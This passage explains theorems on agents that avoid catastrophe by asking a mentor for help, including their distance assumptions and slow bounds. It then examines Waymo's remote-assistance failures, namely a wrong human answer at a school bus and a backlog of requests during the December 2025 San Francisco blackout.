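For example, with L = 1, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions to the mentor, the agent gets no answers in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. About 450,000 of its guesses are wrong, and each adds an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. This result depends on the number of sections. With a million sections, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

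### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

In the proof, the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, but the positive result requires it to belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension* d, which means a good learner makes at most d mistakes when predicting the mentor, even if an opponent chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension also suffices if the inputs are random enough not to concentrate on a few points.

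With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the input is. Then reduce the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answer.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
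4. Find the nearest stored input on which the mentor chose that same action. If it is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the answer.
5. If it is within the threshold, take the proposed action.

The random questions in step 2 limit how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor. The distance check in step 4 limits the harm from each such mistake, because the mentor took the same action on a similar input.

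Plaut and colleagues proved that total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The table gives the rates for inputs described by a single number, ignoring constants and logarithms and taking L = 1.

| Steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
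| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

The agent makes more mistakes in a longer run, but their total risk is lower because the agent knows the run's length, T, in advance and uses a stricter distance threshold when T is larger. Within a single run, the risk already taken does not decline.

### Earning reward where some steps are irreversible

This theorem only requires the agent to avoid catastrophe, so an agent could satisfy it without achieving anything. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, under similar assumptions. It compares the total reward of the agent and the mentor when each starts from the same place and lives with the results of its own actions. If the agent goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the agent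 therefore falls further behind at every later step.

The algorithm has the same two parts, an ordinary learner and a distance check. The new proof shows that the loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, measured as a sum over steps. Intuitively, if the agent has a 3% total chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would, and the reward per step is at most 1, it loses about 3% of the maximum reward.

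For inputs described by n numbers, the limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Averaged over T steps, each limit is T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks very slowly as T grows when n is large. The next table again ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing an input (n) | Exponent | Average after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
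| 1 | 0.750 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 0.833 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.917 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10^202 |

At 1,000 steps a second, 10^22 steps would take more than 300 billion years. If n were 3,072, the number of values in a small colour photograph, the last column would be 10^6,146. The limit on questions also includes the nth power of the largest distance between inputs, so the real figures are worse if that distance exceeds 1.

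Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are "only barely sublinear" for large n and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The limits grow this quickly because the mentor's answers must cover the whole space of inputs. They suggest that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. The limits are also worst-case, and a good description of the situation might need far fewer numbers than the raw image.

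### Does the distance assume what was to be proved?

The guarantee requires a distance measure under which the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in nearby situations. But recognising one's limits is difficult largely because it is hard to know which situations are similar in the ways that matter. Suppose a self-driving car has learned from its mentor to continue along a clear street, and then encounters the same street with a thin power cable lying across it. If the distance measure treats the two scenes as close, the car continues without asking for help.

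Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't need to know how to represent its situation as a list of numbers. A suitable representation only has to exist, and the agent has to be able to find the distance to the nearest stored input, perhaps with an out-of-distribution detector. The agent doesn't need to know L either. The later paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot exceeds 3 millimetres, a representation that treats size as a single number may violate the assumption for spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, and a better one would place them far apart.

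This reply weakens the assumption but doesn't remove the problem. Somebody still has to supply distances that place the two spots far apart, even if nobody writes down the representation behind them. Real detectors often fail at this, and the one described earlier could barely tell dogs from cats. Plaut and colleagues concede that their method's requirement is comparable to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which remains a major open problem.

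The constant L also matters, even though the algorithm doesn't use it. In the first row of the table for single-number inputs, the limit on total added risk is 1% if L is 1, but 100% if L is 100, which guarantees nothing. A few very abrupt dangers can make L that large.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, however. The 2024 paper proves that without local generalization, an agent cannot guarantee safety even if the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are fairly random. If every mistake could be fatal, the agent would have to make none. KWIK learners meet that standard, but they may have to abstain an enormous number of times. The theorems by Plaut and colleagues therefore reduce the problem of avoiding catastrophe to one of measuring similarity, which is useful if developers can build a reliable measure.

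### When the mentor is wrong

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so an agent that copies its mentor's fatal mistake has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no such mentor exists. A truly novel situation may be new to the mentor as well. Cohen and Hutter warn that a human supervisor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never carry it out.

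When one of Waymo's driverless taxis is uncertain, it can send a question to a human remote assistance agent, much like asking a mentor. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, but did not crash.

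The car had stopped and asked the right question, but the person who answered was wrong. In the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, a wrong answer could do further harm, because the agent may store it and rely on it to take the same action near other buses.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance as advice that the car can reject. This gives some protection against bad advice, but only if the car can tell when its own assessment is more reliable than the human's.

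### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion in some cases.

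Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They navigated the dark signals without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure does not measure how often cars waited for confirmation. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

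Theorems about mentors generally count the questions an agent asks and assume each gets an immediate answer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 30 cars need help at any moment, and the number almost never reaches 70. During a power cut, the cars' needs are no longer independent, because many cars meet the same puzzling situation at once.

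Suppose 700 cars share 70 agents and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can give 140 answers a minute, or one per car every five minutes. If each car drives for ten minutes between questions, there is hardly any queue. If dark signals make each car ask after one minute of driving, it waits about four minutes for an answer. The cars then spend most of their time blocking the road, even if they ask at the right moments.

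Waiting for an answer was harmful. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A human agent who considers each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

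Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account that the cars handled most dark signals but the people answering their questions could not keep up. However, the number of questions also depended on the software. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

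Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for help less often. According to its filing, it has also added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in a different kind of emergency. If an earthquake left debris on hundreds of streets, for example, the cars might again have good reason to ask all at once.
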